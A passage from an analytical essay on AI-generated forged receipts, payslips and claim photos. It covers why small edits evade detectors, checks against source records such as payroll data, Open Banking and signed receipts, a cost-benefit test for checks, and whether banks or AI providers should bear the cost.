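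A small edit is hard to detect because most of the picture is still genuine. If the photo of the dinner receipt measures 1,000 by 1,500 pixels and each new digit takes up 20 by 30, the two digits in the total cover 1,200 of 1.5 million pixels, or 0.08%. The paper, the shadow and the camera noise around them can remain, and detectors use these features to identify real photos.

Many detectors also examine only a square cut from the centre of the image. A square 336 pixels wide would cover about 7.5% of this photo and miss the total near the bottom of the receipt. Fu and colleagues scored 25 squares from each image and found that the gap between the most suspicious square and the central one was larger in documents than in ordinary photos, because blank paper holds few traces and most of the evidence lies around the letters. Choosing the area with the most text raised their detector's average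 accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

Edited documents aren't always harder to detect than fully generated ones. Seedream's edits were as easy to detect as the documents it generated from scratch, perhaps because it redraws the whole image and leaves traces everywhere. The hardest forgeries to detect would come from an editor that changes only the digits and leaves every other pixel unchanged.

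Fakes can also get past identity checks that rely on images. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026) tested how well publicly available models could detect synthetic identity cards of a kind they had not seen before. At a strict security setting, even the best model accepted more than a quarter of the fakes.

### Records that don't depend on appearance

A relying party can avoid these difficulties by getting the information directly from a source that holds it. In the United States, a mortgage lender can buy employment and salary data from Equifax, a credit bureau that collects payroll records from employers. The lender can also get a borrower's tax record from the Internal Revenue Service for a few dollars, with the borrower's signed consent. The tax record covers last year, so it won't confirm a new job. Equifax's data is more current but costs more, and in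 2024 a mortgage lender sued the company, alleging that it had used monopoly power to raise prices.

In Britain, customers can let a lender read their transactions directly from their bank through Open Banking, which had more than 15 million users in 2025. If an applicant submits an AI-generated payslip showing £3,900, the lender can see that the account received only £2,100, however realistic the image looks. Applicants give up more privacy this way than by sending a payslip, because months of transactions also show where they shop, drink and see a doctor.

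People who are paid in cash, work for themselves or have recently immigrated may have no such records. A lender that wants their business must still accept documents from them, and forgers will then claim to be in the same position. The lender can call these applicants' employers, using a number it found itself rather than the one on the payslip.

Employers have the simplest check, which is to compare a receipt with the company card statement. This is less reliable when an employee pays with her own card, because she could edit the image of her statement too. An employer could also pay a flat dinner allowance instead of asking for receipts, because American tax rules generally don't require a receipt for a travel expense under $75, other than lodging. The allowance would overpay people who eat cheaply, but nobody could gain by editing a receipt.

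Insurers often have no record of the damage to check a photo against. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's note, suggests asking for several photos from different angles that include an object of known size, requesting original files or papers by post, inspecting the damage on a live video call, and making more visits. On a video call the adjuster chooses where the camera points, so a prepared picture is much less useful. The firm warns insurers against delaying or wrongly refusing honest claims. It also notes that when the proof of fraud isn't conclusive, insurers often pay the undisputed part of an inflated claim, which limits the harm if the suspicion is mistaken.

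Reading a passport's chip defeats any edit to the printed page, but Das and colleagues point out that chips don't suit many remote checks and that criminals can relay the signal from a genuine chip.

A few countries have extended digital signatures to everyday documents. Mexican employers must issue payslips as signed electronic tax records, and anyone with the details printed on a payslip can look it up on the tax authority's website. Since 2017, Austrian tills have had to sign receipts and print a code containing the date, the amounts and the signature. If someone used an image-editing model to change the total on a dinner receipt, the code would still contain the real figure, unless the model had garbled the code. Both governments introduced these systems to collect tax, but employers and lenders can also use them against forgery, with no extra work for honest claimants. However, a signature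 can't show that the dinner was for work, and a sham company can sign an invoice for repairs it never made.

### What a check is worth

Checking every document is worthwhile if

cost of the check < share of documents that are forged × share of forgeries caught × loss per forgery

With assumed rates, and a check that catches 90% of forgeries, the limits are very different for different documents.

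| Document | Share forged | Loss per forgery | Most that a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner receipt | 0.5% | $100 | $0.45 |
| Repair invoice | 2% | $500 | $9 |
| Payslip for a car loan | 1% | $5,000 | $45 |

Software that matches receipts to a card statement can meet the first limit, but a phone call to the restaurant can't. A 15-minute video inspection costs $10 if the adjuster costs $40 an hour. That is slightly too much to spend on every repair invoice, but well worth spending on claims that already look odd. If one in ten of those claims is forged, an inspection is worth up to $45.

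For payslips, the lender looks like the cheapest cost avoider. A $10 inquiry on each of 100 applications costs $1,000 and prevents $4,500 of losses, so the lender spends 22 cents per dollar saved. The payslip filter in the negligence example cost 37 cents per dollar saved if half of the refused forgers gave up, and 93 cents if a fifth did. These figures rest on assumed rates, but the lender also has an advantage that doesn't depend on them, since a forger who switches tools still has to get past the lender's inquiry.

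The provider's filter and lenders' checks with the source also partly replace each other. If every lender caught 90% of false payslips by asking the source, the filter would prevent at most $400,000 of losses a year instead of $4 million, and would no longer be worth its cost of $1.49 million. Until lenders do that, the filter may be worth its cost. A provider's reasonable duty therefore depends on how many relying parties still judge documents by their appearance.

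Many relying parties still check images by eye because somebody else bears the loss. A manager who approves a padded dinner claim doesn't pay for it, and a lender that sells its loans may have passed on the risk before the borrower defaults. Contracts can correct this incentive. Since 2016, Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, has relieved them of some liability for a borrower's misstated income if they confirmed the income through its approved data sources. Lenders also have a reason to catch forgeries early. Rebecca Seward of Ocrolus, which screens documents for mortgage lenders, told Sexton that finding a bad file late is expensive because the lender has already paid to process it.

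A person still needs to interpret screening results. Ocrolus checks whether a document's figures add up, whether its metadata names an editing tool, and whether its pixels have been altered. But Seward notes that a borrower may have crossed out an account number just to keep it private.

### JPMorgan Chase and the source of the fraud

Banks argue that they can't do all this alone. In its reply to The Atlantic, Chase asked AI companies to help stop such crimes "at the source". Jamie Dimon, chief executive of Chase's parent, JPMorgan Chase, had already used that phrase in the shareholder letter in the company's 2024 annual report, where he made the same request of law enforcement, retailers, social media and telecom companies, according to American Banker's *Chase launches new anti-scam program*. Chase later added technology companies to the list. In May 2026 JPMorgan put nearly $14 million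 into seven anti-scam organisations and projects, according to Axios' *JPMorgan invests $14M in projects to fight scams* (2026).

Banks have the strongest case for placing duties on providers when scammers target their customers. A customer who receives a convincing fake Chase alert may send money to a criminal without checking with Chase. The bank then has no document to inspect and may see only a payment that its customer authorised. A provider that refused to draw alerts with a real bank's logo would interrupt the scam earlier than the bank can, and few honest users need such images.

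The case for a duty on AI providers is weaker where the bank itself accepts the picture. J.P. Morgan, the corporate bank of JPMorgan Chase, advises its own clients that they need to know "where to verify against an authoritative source". One accountant told ICAEW more bluntly that systems for proper review "should have been in place anyway", and that companies are only really in trouble if they have a culture of approving claims without checking them. On this view, photos of receipts were never good proof, since anyone with Photoshop or a template could fake one, and AI has only exposed the bad practice of relying on them.

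Blaming the people who accepted the photos is partly unfair. A photo was weak proof, but it was good enough for a $48 dinner as long as forging one took more effort than most employees would spend. Image editors removed that effort, and others are paying to replace the protection it gave. If an insurer with a million small claims a year has to add a $2 check to each, its customers pay the $2 million through their premiums, and no AI company contributes. Calabresi's test can show that the insurer should run the check, but it doesn't settle who should pay for it. A provider could bear part of the cost by giving organizations that rely on images free bulk access to its watermark detector.

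The test also has to account for victims who can take few or no precautions. A nurse whose name a borrower puts on a false payslip never sees the document. Neither she nor a careful provider can stop a lender from approving the loan without asking her employer. A landlord with a single flat can't subscribe to a payroll database, and may have to rely on a phone call or on the applicant opening a banking app in front of him. Both depend on precautions that others take, including the companies that issue the genuine documents.

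Chase could digitally sign every statement it issues, so that any later edit would invalidate the signature, and lenders that knew this would reject unsigned ones. It could also let other lenders read a customer's balance directly at low cost, with the customer's consent. In 2025 JPMorgan instead began negotiating fees with the data companies that carry out such checks, arguing that they should help pay for the systems they use. The fees may be justified, but they make it more expensive to check a customer's income with Chase than to accept a picture of a Chase statement.
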